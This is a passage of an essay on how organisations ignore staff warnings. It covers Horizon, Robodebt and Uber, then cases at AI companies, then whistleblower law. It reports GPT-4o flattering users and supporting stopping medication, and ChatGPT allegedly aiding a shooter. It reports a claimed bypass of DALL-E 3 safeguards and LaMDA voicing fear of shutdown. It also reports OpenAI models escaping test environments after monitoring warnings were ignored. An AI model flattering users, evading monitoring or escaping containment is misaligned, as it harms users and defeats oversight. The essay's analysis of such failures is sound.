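In Britain, the people who run local post office branches spoke up, often repeatedly, about Horizon, the accounting system built by Fujitsu that the Post Office gave its branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters run most branches, and the Post Office expected them to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed themselves. Many soon found shortfalls they could not explain. Jo Hamilton, who had a branch in a Hampshire village, called the helpline about a gap of roughly £2,000, followed the instructions, and watched the gap double on the screen.

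Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times as his losses grew to about £25,000. The Post Office sued him for the money. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the High Court concluded that Horizon had been working properly. He had to pay the shortfall and £321,000 in legal costs, which bankrupted him. More than 900 people were convicted of theft, false accounting or similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

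The subpostmasters had their till records and their own cash counts. They did not have Fujitsu's log of known errors or the records showing that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. To prove that the computer was wrong, they needed documents that belonged to the organisation accusing them.

Their complaints were also much stronger evidence together than apart, because subpostmasters in distant villages who had never met were nearly independent witnesses. The helpline received all their calls, yet many subpostmasters recall being told that nobody else had the problem. Repeated calls should also have raised some doubt about theft. Someone hiding stolen money has little reason to ask for an investigation 91 times, although a thief might report a shortfall as cover.

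English law made the imbalance worse. Until 2000, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, called it impractical. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant only had to point to some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then had to prove that the machine was reliable. But a subpostmaster with no access to the error log often had no such evidence, so the prosecution didn't have to prove anything about the computer's reliability.

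The subpostmasters' prospects improved when 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued together and obtained Fujitsu's records. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could and did cause shortfalls in branch accounts. The judge compared the Post Office's defence of the system to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament cleared hundreds more by an Act in 2024.

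That Act left the presumption about computers in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing it for criminal cases. Any replacement has to distinguish complicated systems like Horizon from routine digital evidence such as text messages or photographs, because requiring expert proof for every phone record would slow down most trials.

### How averaging creates a debt

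Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of its inquiry into officials' conduct. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its agency Centrelink, compared the earnings people had reported to it with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious differences a year by checking the file, calling the person and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. Robodebt aimed to cover 866,857 differences with as little human work as possible, according to the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). If the person did not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly across the period and calculated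 a debt from the average.

The law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. Suppose someone called Mia works full time from July to December and earns A$1,000 a fortnight. In January she stops work to study, claims a benefit and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer has told the tax office only that it paid her A$13,000 during the tax year, which runs from July to June. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight.

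| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Mia earned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit claimed | None | Full rate |
| What the software assumes she earned | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | None | A$200 |

The software divides A$13,000 by 26 fortnights and gets A$500 a fortnight. That is A$400 above the limit, so each benefit payment looks A$200 too high. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$2,600, and a 10 percent penalty brings it to A$2,860, although Mia owes nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software could have spread the money over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt.

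Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had worked for half a year and studied for the other half, much like Mia. Such uneven incomes were normal. An analysis of official data, prepared for the Royal Commission and published by Austaxpolicy, covers people on benefits who had earnings. Fewer than 3 percent of those on youth payments had a stable income across the year, compared with around 5 percent of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit.

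People could correct the figure by producing payslips, sometimes from five years earlier, though the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for only six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. When someone did not, possibly because the letter had gone to an old address, the software used the average.

### Colleen Taylor's emails

Colleen Taylor was a Centrelink compliance officer in Queensland who had done these checks under the old system. She could see what had changed without understanding the software, because she had files that showed no debt. In early 2016 she raised this with her supervisor and the department's compliance help desk. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) quotes her warning that "we are being asked to commit a fraudulent act."

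On 25 January 2017, when newspapers were full of complaints about false debts, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, told staff in a message that there had been no change in how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor knew this was wrong. The Canberra Times reports that in February she wrote directly to Campbell, describing herself as a loyal employee who had only ever raised concerns in-house, and told Campbell that she was "being misled". The exhibit list in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Day 19 − Hearing Block 2, 13 December 2022* (2022) gives the email's title as a "respectful correction" to Campbell's message. It also lists a separate written response and Taylor's emails about her concerns from January 2016.

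Few frontline warnings are as thorough as Taylor's. She compared the old procedure with the new one, had real files to support her, and explained the harm. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service* quotes her as writing that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers".

Senior officials met Taylor and assured her that they were considering her suggestions. Campbell told the Royal Commission that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had passed them to "the relevant line area", according to The Northern Daily Leader. The complaint therefore went to the part of the department it was about, not to the lawyers. Taylor retired in July 2017, convinced that nothing would change, and later said she had felt there was "no other option".

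Taylor had assumed Campbell did not know. The Royal Commission found that Campbell knew the January message was false. It also found that she had stayed silent despite knowing that the original proposal would mislead the cabinet by leaving out averaging. Campbell had called that omission an oversight. If the Commission was right, Campbell would have learned little that mattered from a clearer explanation of averaging. Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law.

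### The managers who also failed

People far above Taylor failed too, so her low rank does not fully explain why her warning failed. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Barry Jackson, who was standing in for Campbell in January 2017, heard that the department had "always" used averaging and asked which law allowed it. He asked again by email two days later. The deputy secretary in charge replied that averaging was at least in the policy, and that the legal question was complex. The Royal Commission found that Campbell later told officials to stop working on an answer, out of concern that the ombudsman might learn the scheme was unlawful.

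Karen Harfield, the senior manager running the online system, testified that she had suggested declaring a major incident and rethinking the scheme's assumptions. By her account, the deputy secretary angrily told her that such decisions were not hers to make. The department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, recommended a full outside legal review, but it did not happen and she did not press the point. She told investigators that she had not known whether there was a problem, and that she doubted she would have been "brave enough" to confront the deputy secretary directly.

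An outside check also failed when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. Anyone who complained after that had to argue against an official finding. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the ombudsman during the investigation.

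Robodebt ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. The New Daily (2024) reports that the government had taken more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people through the scheme, and agreed in 2020 to pay A$1.8 billion in repayments and compensation. The cabinet had expected to save A$1.7 billion when it approved the package of measures that included Robodebt. Several families have linked suicides to the debts.

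Accountability came late and was limited. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times, including by failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblower complaints. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Wilson and Mark Withnell, a manager who had helped design the scheme, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including Campbell and the former minister Scott Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution, because criminal courts could not admit key statements they had made to investigators. Its inquiry covered how officials had dealt with the cabinet, the ombudsman and legal advice, not how managers had treated staff who objected.

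That question is now before a court. *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Jeannie-Marie Blake, another compliance officer, is suing the Australian government. Blake alleges that when she objected to averaging in mid-2016, her team leader told her she could carry on with the work, ask for a transfer or leave the public service. She also alleges that managers checked her work more closely after she testified to the Royal Commission in January 2023. The government denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness. No court has ruled on the claims.

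The denial shows why a written record matters. Taylor's emails leave little doubt about what she told her department and when, while a 2016 conversation with a team leader is much harder to prove ten years later. Other frontline workers made late submissions to the Royal Commission anonymously because they feared repercussions (Johnson, 2023).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency consult frontline staff when it designs new programmes, that managers have a process for reviewing and answering staff feedback, and that senior officials spend some time serving the public themselves. These changes would make it easier for someone like Taylor to be heard before a minister has announced the savings, but they would help less when a senior official already knows what staff are trying to say.

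### Five days before the crash in Tempe

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving truck group, emailed the head of the company's self-driving unit and other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, published the story that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

Miller wrote that the cars were routinely in accidents, usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. A car had been damaged nearly every other day in February. "We shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles," he wrote. He also wrote that a car in Pittsburgh had driven onto a pavement the previous November, and complained that the report had gone unattended for days. He thought some operators had not been properly vetted or trained.

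He also proposed that Uber cut the number of cars on the road by 85 percent and put two people in each one. Uber had used two until the autumn of 2017, when it switched to a single operator on most trips.

On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car with one operator struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her and was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The board mainly blamed the operator's inattention, but also criticised Uber's weak safety procedures and poor oversight of its operators.

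Miller's figures were useful because minor collisions happen often enough to be counted. American roads at the time had slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven. Uber's test fleet had driven a few million miles, so even a fleet several times as deadly as ordinary traffic would probably not have killed anyone yet. The absence of deaths therefore gave executives almost no evidence that the fleet was safe.

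The figures were open to some dispute. The safety board counted 37 crashes involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode over the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Miller was evidently counting more, perhaps including scrapes while a person was driving. He had blamed operators as well as software, and a second person in the car would have helped with both, though an executive could fairly have asked how many of the collisions were the software's fault.

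After the email, Uber's managers had only three full working days before the weekend of the crash. That was too little time to investigate every claim or retrain a workforce, so the case is weaker evidence of deliberate neglect than Robodebt, where warnings continued for years. The managers did have time to take some of the cars off the road while someone looked into the claims. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and used far fewer cars, much as Miller had proposed.

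### When good evidence does not lead to action

| Case | What people saw | What they could show | Who received the warning | What answer came |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Ontario, 1989 | Snow on the wings | The wings themselves | Nobody who could stop the take-off | None, because nobody told the pilots |
| Horizon, from 1999 | Shortfalls they could not explain | Till records and cash counts | Helpline, investigators, courts | Demands for money, then prosecution |
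| Robodebt, 2016–2017 | Debts that the files contradicted | Files, the old procedure, dated emails | Supervisor, help desk, head of department | A meeting and an assurance |
| Uber, 2018 | Frequent collisions and poor operators | Collision counts and a specific near miss | Head of the unit, executives, lawyers | No change before the crash |

Better evidence would have made the most difference to the subpostmasters. They eventually won their case with Fujitsu's records, and Castleton might have kept his branch if he had been able to see them in 2004. At Dryden the evidence was already good enough, but no flight attendant felt entitled to phone the cockpit. Taylor and Miller both used their evidence to describe a pattern as well as single incidents, explained the harm, and wrote to people with the power to act.

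These two cases show that staff can document a problem well, take it to senior leaders and still fail to get action. They are too few to show that evidence seldom works.

Hindsight probably exaggerates how obvious the danger at Uber was, because an earlier complaint about collisions is much more striking to an executive who has just read about a fatal crash. It is a poor explanation for Robodebt. A warning may look less convincing among the many emails a department head gets, but the acting head of the department asked the right legal question in one sentence and still did not get a clear answer.

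The listeners' interests explain more about how they responded. Robodebt's savings depended on averaging, so accepting Taylor's point meant giving up those savings as well as correcting the method. Miller asked Uber to take most of its test cars off the road. Near and Miceli had predicted that organisations would resist complaints about activities they depend on, whoever complained, and Robodebt fits this closely. By contrast, the hospital physicist in Tyler could take the Therac-25 out of service himself as soon as the operator told him what had happened.

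In both the Horizon and Robodebt cases, the organisation gave way after people took it to court, where it had to produce its records or defend its legal position. In the Robodebt case, the ombudsman's independence was not enough by itself, because the ombudsman relied on officials to hand over the right documents and explain them honestly. The Royal Commission later recommended giving departments a legal duty to help the ombudsman and strengthening the ombudsman's power to obtain information.

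Explaining the missing disabilities more clearly may not help Dana if her director has promised savings from the tool. She should ask for a reply by a set date and find out who has the authority to hold back the refusal letters. At their meeting, officials assured Taylor that they were considering her suggestions, which committed nobody to anything. A dated refusal from a named manager would have been more useful, because she could have taken it to someone else.

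She had kept her emails, and in December 2022, almost seven years after she wrote the first one, the Royal Commission entered them as exhibits and questioned officials about what they had known.

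## Ignored and disputed warnings at AI companies

The Royal Commission that examined Robodebt could make officials hand over their emails and answer questions about them. No public inquiry has yet done this at an AI company. Outsiders know about the six cases below from press reports, the companies' own statements and, in one case, undecided lawsuits.

Most of the people who gave these warnings probably had some relevant expertise. Two were software engineers, some reviewed or shaped model behavior as their job, and the jobs of the others aren't public. Their cases are still relevant to people like Dana and the chat reviewer, because several of them had no technical proof, and those who understood the systems did not always do better.

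### The user in Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human review. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, and Mother Jones (2026) describes a safety team that "grew alarmed". Company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's standard for going to the police, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company banned the account.

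On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old user killed her mother and young half-brother at home, then five students and a teaching assistant at a school in Tumbler Ridge. She injured about two dozen others before killing herself. AP reported ten days later that OpenAI had contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the attack. The company then discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban.

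The employees were worried about a user rather than ChatGPT's behavior, which came under scrutiny later. In April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI for failing to alert the police and for aiding and abetting the attack. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were conversations between the user and ChatGPT, though The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) describes another media report, from November, alleging that ChatGPT had given her advice about weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies. No court has tested these allegations.

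If they are right, anyone who read the flagged chats had two things to report, a dangerous user and a chatbot that was encouraging her. Reporting the chatbot to engineers would not have required giving her name to the police, so it would have raised a much smaller privacy problem. But a reviewer whose job is to decide whether a user has broken the rules may not think to report the chatbot.

### Who overruled the staff

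Thirty people who were at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed new lawsuits on 2 September 2026. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, ratified the decision.

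Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision. Kwon said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no role. In his statement to Bond, he did not say who made the decision.

The plaintiffs' account goes further than the first press reports. According to The Decoder's summary, some employees urged calling the police, while the lawsuits allege that the whole investigations team recommended it. The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. All thirty complaints may rely on the same information.

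British Columbia's government filed its own suit on 21 September, also alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that leaders did not act. But according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province relies partly on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, so its suit only partly corroborates the others. The suit also cites whistleblowers, who could provide new evidence if they were in the discussions.

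Messages and meeting notes from June 2025 would probably settle who recommended what. As with Horizon, the defendant holds most of the records. Bond reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the first seven cases, arguing that British Columbia would be a better place to hear them. By 18 September it had filed dozens of such motions, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

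### Privacy and the threshold for calling the police

OpenAI's strongest defence is that most people who write about violence are not planning any. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that OpenAI had not identified credible and imminent planning in what it could see in June 2025. She said the company had to look for signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority who use ChatGPT responsibly. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that making chatbot companies liable for reporting private conversations to the police would create its own risks.

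Suppose reviewers read 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence, and five belong to people who will attack someone. If four of those five and 3 percent of the rest alarm the reviewers, they will want to refer about 304 accounts. Only four of those referrals, or one in 76, would be correct.

Under the rule for checking, such a low chance could still justify a referral, since an attack may kill several people. Whether it does depends on how the police respond. Quietly searching their own records takes little effort and harms almost nobody, but sending armed officers to the homes of 300 novelists, angry teenagers and worried parents would do real harm.

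A records search might have helped. AP reports that the user had a history of mental health contacts with the police. OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not know this, and the police did not know about the chats. Nobody can say whether officers would have prevented the attack if they had seen the chats alongside that history.

OpenAI has since changed its threshold. O'Leary wrote that the criteria are now more flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. She added that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today. The company had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months" before her letter, so the attack did not prompt all of the change. If the looser criteria were already in use before February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had banned earlier, but O'Leary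 does not say whether it did.

In April, Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

The same month, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) described the company's review process in more detail. Trained reviewers read flagged chats in context and pass the most worrying on for deeper investigation using structured criteria, where mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. Users can appeal bans, but the company describes no similar appeal for a reviewer who thinks it should have called the police. Reviewers may also have little time to press a case. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading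 the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

Employees who lose an argument like this one can still ask who will watch for a new account from the same person and what further sign would reopen the case. They can ask both questions without disputing the decision not to call the police. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but it did not find the second account until after the police released the attacker's name.

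### When testers and metrics disagree

The example of the chat reviewer who thinks a model has become too flattering closely resembles what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI said some of its expert testers had thought the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI described the staff who do this hands-on testing as experienced model designers. The testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and did not explicitly report that it flattered users.

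Standard tests showed no problems, and the update did well in A/B tests, in which a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with people who still have the old one. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured flattery. OpenAI chose to go by the favourable results rather than a few people's impressions, and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

Users soon posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its review, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and acknowledged that the testers had been hinting at something important.

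The A/B tests involved far more people than the hands-on testing, but a larger sample only reduces random error. It doesn't show whether the answers users like are good for them. Someone who enjoys flattery may rate an answer highly and come back the next day even if the advice is bad, so a harmful answer can register as a success. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which OpenAI thought could favour more agreeable answers.

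The arithmetic for weak reports can show how much the good test result should have counted. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavior problem, and testers say "off" about 60 percent of the bad updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. Their complaint triples the odds of a problem, raising its probability from 10 to 25 percent. Now suppose 90 percent of sound updates do well in A/B tests, and so do 80 percent of bad ones, because the problem is flattery and people like it. A good result then lowers the probability of a problem only from 25 to 23 percent. If the tests caught flattery more reliably, so that only 20 percent of bad updates passed, the same result would lower the probability to about 7 percent.

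When testers' concerns conflict with a good result on a metric, a manager should ask whether the metric would have looked different if the testers were right. If not, the good result is little reason to ignore them.

Testers can also turn an impression into a count by giving the old and new versions the same 20 questions, hiding which answer came from which, and asking a colleague to pick the more flattering answer in each pair. If the versions were equally flattering, the colleague would pick the new one at least 16 times in only about 6 of every 1,000 such tests, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for that result. The questions should include some where an honest answer would be unwelcome, such as a request for feedback on a poor business plan. The testers also had a written standard to cite, since OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already ruled out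 flattery.

Even a proper study may not be enough if a company demands more rigour from a warning than from good news. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching chats for signs of psychological distress. In March 2025, OpenAI and an MIT lab had published troubling findings about heavy users. Safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. According to the extract on the MIT Media Lab's site, three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion about breaks until months later, after reports of severe effects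 on some users.

The colleagues may have been right about the study, but a simple reminder to take a break required much weaker evidence than withdrawing the model would have.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over behavior problems, even when the evidence is an impression and the A/B tests look good. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of a company saying it should have given more weight to people who couldn't prove their concern.

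### What Google's testers wrote about Bard

Google asked its employees to test Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, before the chatbot's public release in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that one tester had called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". One employee wrote that Bard's advice on landing a plane would often lead to a crash, and another wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, a message on an internal discussion group asking Google not to launch Bard had received nearly 7,000 views, and many readers agreed with it. Bloomberg did not give the testers' jobs, so they may have included engineers, salespeople or both.

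The comments about planes and diving were much more useful than the insults because each named a subject, a kind of answer and a likely injury. Someone could have asked Bard the same questions 20 times and counted the dangerous answers. The number of views was weaker evidence than it looked, since people could read the message without having tested Bard.

According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's head of AI governance, Jen Gennai, overruled a risk assessment by members of her team, who had concluded that Bard, the chatbot later renamed Gemini, was not ready. Gennai said instead that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited, experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google released Bard as an experiment that might give wrong answers.

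Google's managers knew that Bard made mistakes and warned users in a disclaimer. They disagreed with some of their staff about how many mistakes were acceptable in a public experiment. More examples of bad answers could not settle that disagreement, but agreeing on a limit before the test might have. If managers had required Bard to give dangerous advice in fewer than, say, one in 200 answers to questions about physical safety, the testers could have shown that it failed to meet that limit.

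### Images that anyone could produce

Shane Jones was a software engineering manager at Microsoft who did not work on its AI products. In late 2023, he spent his own time testing the company's image generator, now called Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model.

Jones first reported what he described as a way around the model's safeguards, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. In December, having received no satisfactory answer, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He took it down when Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington State's attorney general. Microsoft and OpenAI said they had investigated and found that his technique did not get past their safety systems.

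His next complaint was harder to dismiss because it did not depend on any technique. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, to say that ordinary requests produced disturbing pictures. The prompt "pro-choice" produced demons and violent scenes, and "car accident" produced sexualised women beside wrecked cars. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, add warnings, and change the Android app's rating, which presented it as suitable for everyone.

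CNBC journalists entered similar requests and got similar pictures. Within days of their story, Microsoft had blocked several of the phrases. Before the story, Jones had spent about three months on internal reports, letters and meetings. He told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 pieces of feedback a day and could investigate only the worst problems.

Jones already had the pictures when the company was not acting on them, so CNBC's audience, rather than better evidence, must have made much of the difference. But CNBC could publish with confidence because its journalists could try the tool themselves and did not have to trust him. A caseworker can't let a newspaper try her office's tool, and sending journalists clients' files could be illegal. She can, however, give a colleague in another office the wording of an invented application and ask what the tool leaves out.

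Microsoft's response was also narrower than his request. Blocking a phrase takes little work but doesn't change the model, so a slightly different phrase may still produce the same kind of picture. Staff who report a fault with a few examples should say that these are only examples, and test new ones after the repair.

### What Blake Lemoine's transcripts could show

An accurate transcript may not support the claim someone bases on it. Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's responsible AI group, began testing a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 to see whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient, meaning it had feelings or experiences. In April 2022 he sent executives a document containing a long interview in which LaMDA called itself a person and described a fear of being turned off.

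Google's reviewers told Lemoine that the evidence did not support his claim. He spoke to people outside the company, and Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. The Washington Post then published his story, and he posted the interview online. Google dismissed him in July, describing his claims as "wholly unfounded".

Lemoine and a colleague had assembled the interview from nine conversations over two days. They had reordered some exchanges and edited some of their own questions, but said they had not altered LaMDA's answers. Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true.

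The transcript was good evidence that LaMDA could talk fluently about having feelings, but it could not show that LaMDA had any, because a model trained on human writing could produce the same sentences either way. The transcript also could not show how often LaMDA made such claims, or whether it would have made them without leading questions. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine said LaMDA had told her what she wanted to hear, but the same explanation could account for its answers to him.

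Complete, unedited logs would have let others see which answers followed leading questions. Lemoine could also have asked LaMDA to argue that it was not sentient, or to speak as something it clearly wasn't. The writer Janelle Shane put similar questions to another language model, GPT-3, after addressing it as a squirrel, and it answered as one. Such tests could have shown how easily LaMDA adopted whatever role a user suggested, though not whether it was sentient, since researchers have no agreed test for that.

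That smaller finding would have made a useful safety report. A chatbot that persuades a trained engineer that it has feelings may well persuade lonely or distressed customers too, and a product team could have acted on that risk without accepting that the chatbot had feelings.

### Two emails about monitoring

In 2026, before anything had gone wrong, two OpenAI employees warned top executives in writing that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no further security protocols.

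Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other organisations. The New York Times had seen the messages, so this warning is better documented than a remembered conversation. The story does not give the employees' jobs. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

The emails may look more prophetic now than when they arrived. The public account does not show whether the employees predicted a breakout or whether the monitoring they wanted would have stopped it. The executives' answer was still poor because it addressed the cost of more monitoring but not the risk of going without it. The lack of earlier incidents should not have reassured them either, since a company that monitors its tests poorly may not notice when something goes wrong.

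An employee who gets such an answer can ask who has accepted the risk of running the tests without this monitoring. An executive may think harder before accepting that risk by name. But asking may hurt the employee personally at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The company and the researchers disagree about the reasons.

### Which evidence moved a company

| Case | What the staff had | What happened before the company changed course | What changed |
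| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tumbler Ridge | A user's chats and their own judgment of the danger | Eight deaths and pressure from ministers, though OpenAI had begun revising its criteria earlier | Looser criteria for telling the police |
| GPT-4o | An impression that the tone was off | Users' screenshots | OpenAI withdrew the update and gave testers' impressions more weight |
| Copilot Designer | Pictures and the words that produced them | A news story whose authors got similar pictures | Microsoft blocked some phrases |
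| Bard | Examples of dangerous advice, and strong opinions | Internal review before launch | By Gennai's account, more safeguards and disclaimers, but no halt |
| LaMDA | An edited interview | Google never accepted the claim | Nothing that Lemoine had asked for |
| OpenAI's model tests | Emails about a missing precaution | The models attacked other organisations | No new protocols before the attacks, according to the employees |

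Microsoft and OpenAI acted fastest, within days, when the public could see the fault and the first repair was easy. Blocking a phrase or restoring the previous week's model is far easier than postponing a launch. There are only six cases, and publicity and easy repairs occurred together, so it's impossible to say which mattered more.

Technical skill did not reliably get people's concerns taken seriously. OpenAI's testers knew the model well, but the company gave more weight to a favourable A/B test than to their concerns. Jones's more technical report led to no change, while the one that finally did required no technical knowledge.

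These six cases, like those that led to public inquiries, leave out most warnings that managers heeded, and confidentiality agreements may stop employees at AI companies from mentioning such warnings. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge OpenAI's promise to let impressions block a launch. The company could help by publishing each year how many launches it delayed or changed because of staff concerns, and how many concerns it overruled.

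## Laws and company policies now in force

Even with a careful record and a good channel, Dana may worry about losing her job. Whistleblower laws mainly forbid retaliation, and a few also require the employer to respond to the concern. Whether a law applies depends on who the reporter works for, what the concern is, who hears it and how strong the reporter's grounds are.

No general US federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, describes a mix of federal laws for particular industries, such as railways and food, alongside state laws and court decisions. A nurse in Illinois and a chat reviewer in California could get very different protection for sending the same report.

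### Reasonable belief

Most of these laws protect a mistaken report if the reporter reasonably believed it. American courts have worked out the details largely under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects staff of publicly traded companies who report certain kinds of fraud. Judges ask whether the reporter really believed that the company had broken the rules, and whether a reasonable person with the same training and experience could have believed it in the same circumstances.

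In *Allen v. Administrative Review Board* (2008), a federal appeals court judged an accountant's belief by what an accountant should know. In *Sylvester v. Parexel* (2011), a case about staff who had reported false entries in drug-trial records, the Labor Department's review board decided that employees who report wrongdoing need not name the exact law they think their employer broke.

British law works similarly. In *Korashi*, a 2011 case brought by a hospital doctor, the Employment Appeal Tribunal gave the example of a healthy young man who dies during an orthopaedic operation. A layperson could reasonably believe that something had gone wrong, but a surgeon, who knows the risks of the operation, would need more evidence.

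Suppose the assistant on Ruth's helpline tells her that it has been sending callers' records to another company. She can't see the logs and may not know that chatbots sometimes make false claims like this, so she could reasonably believe it. An engineer who knows this and could check the logs in five minutes would have weaker grounds for making the same report. Colleagues may take the engineer more seriously simply because of his job, but he must also meet a higher legal standard because of it.

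This latitude has limits. Once someone has shown Ruth logs that contradict the assistant, repeating the claim becomes harder to defend. Her lack of training also doesn't make a law apply to her if that law covers only other people or other subjects, and it doesn't oblige anyone to investigate.

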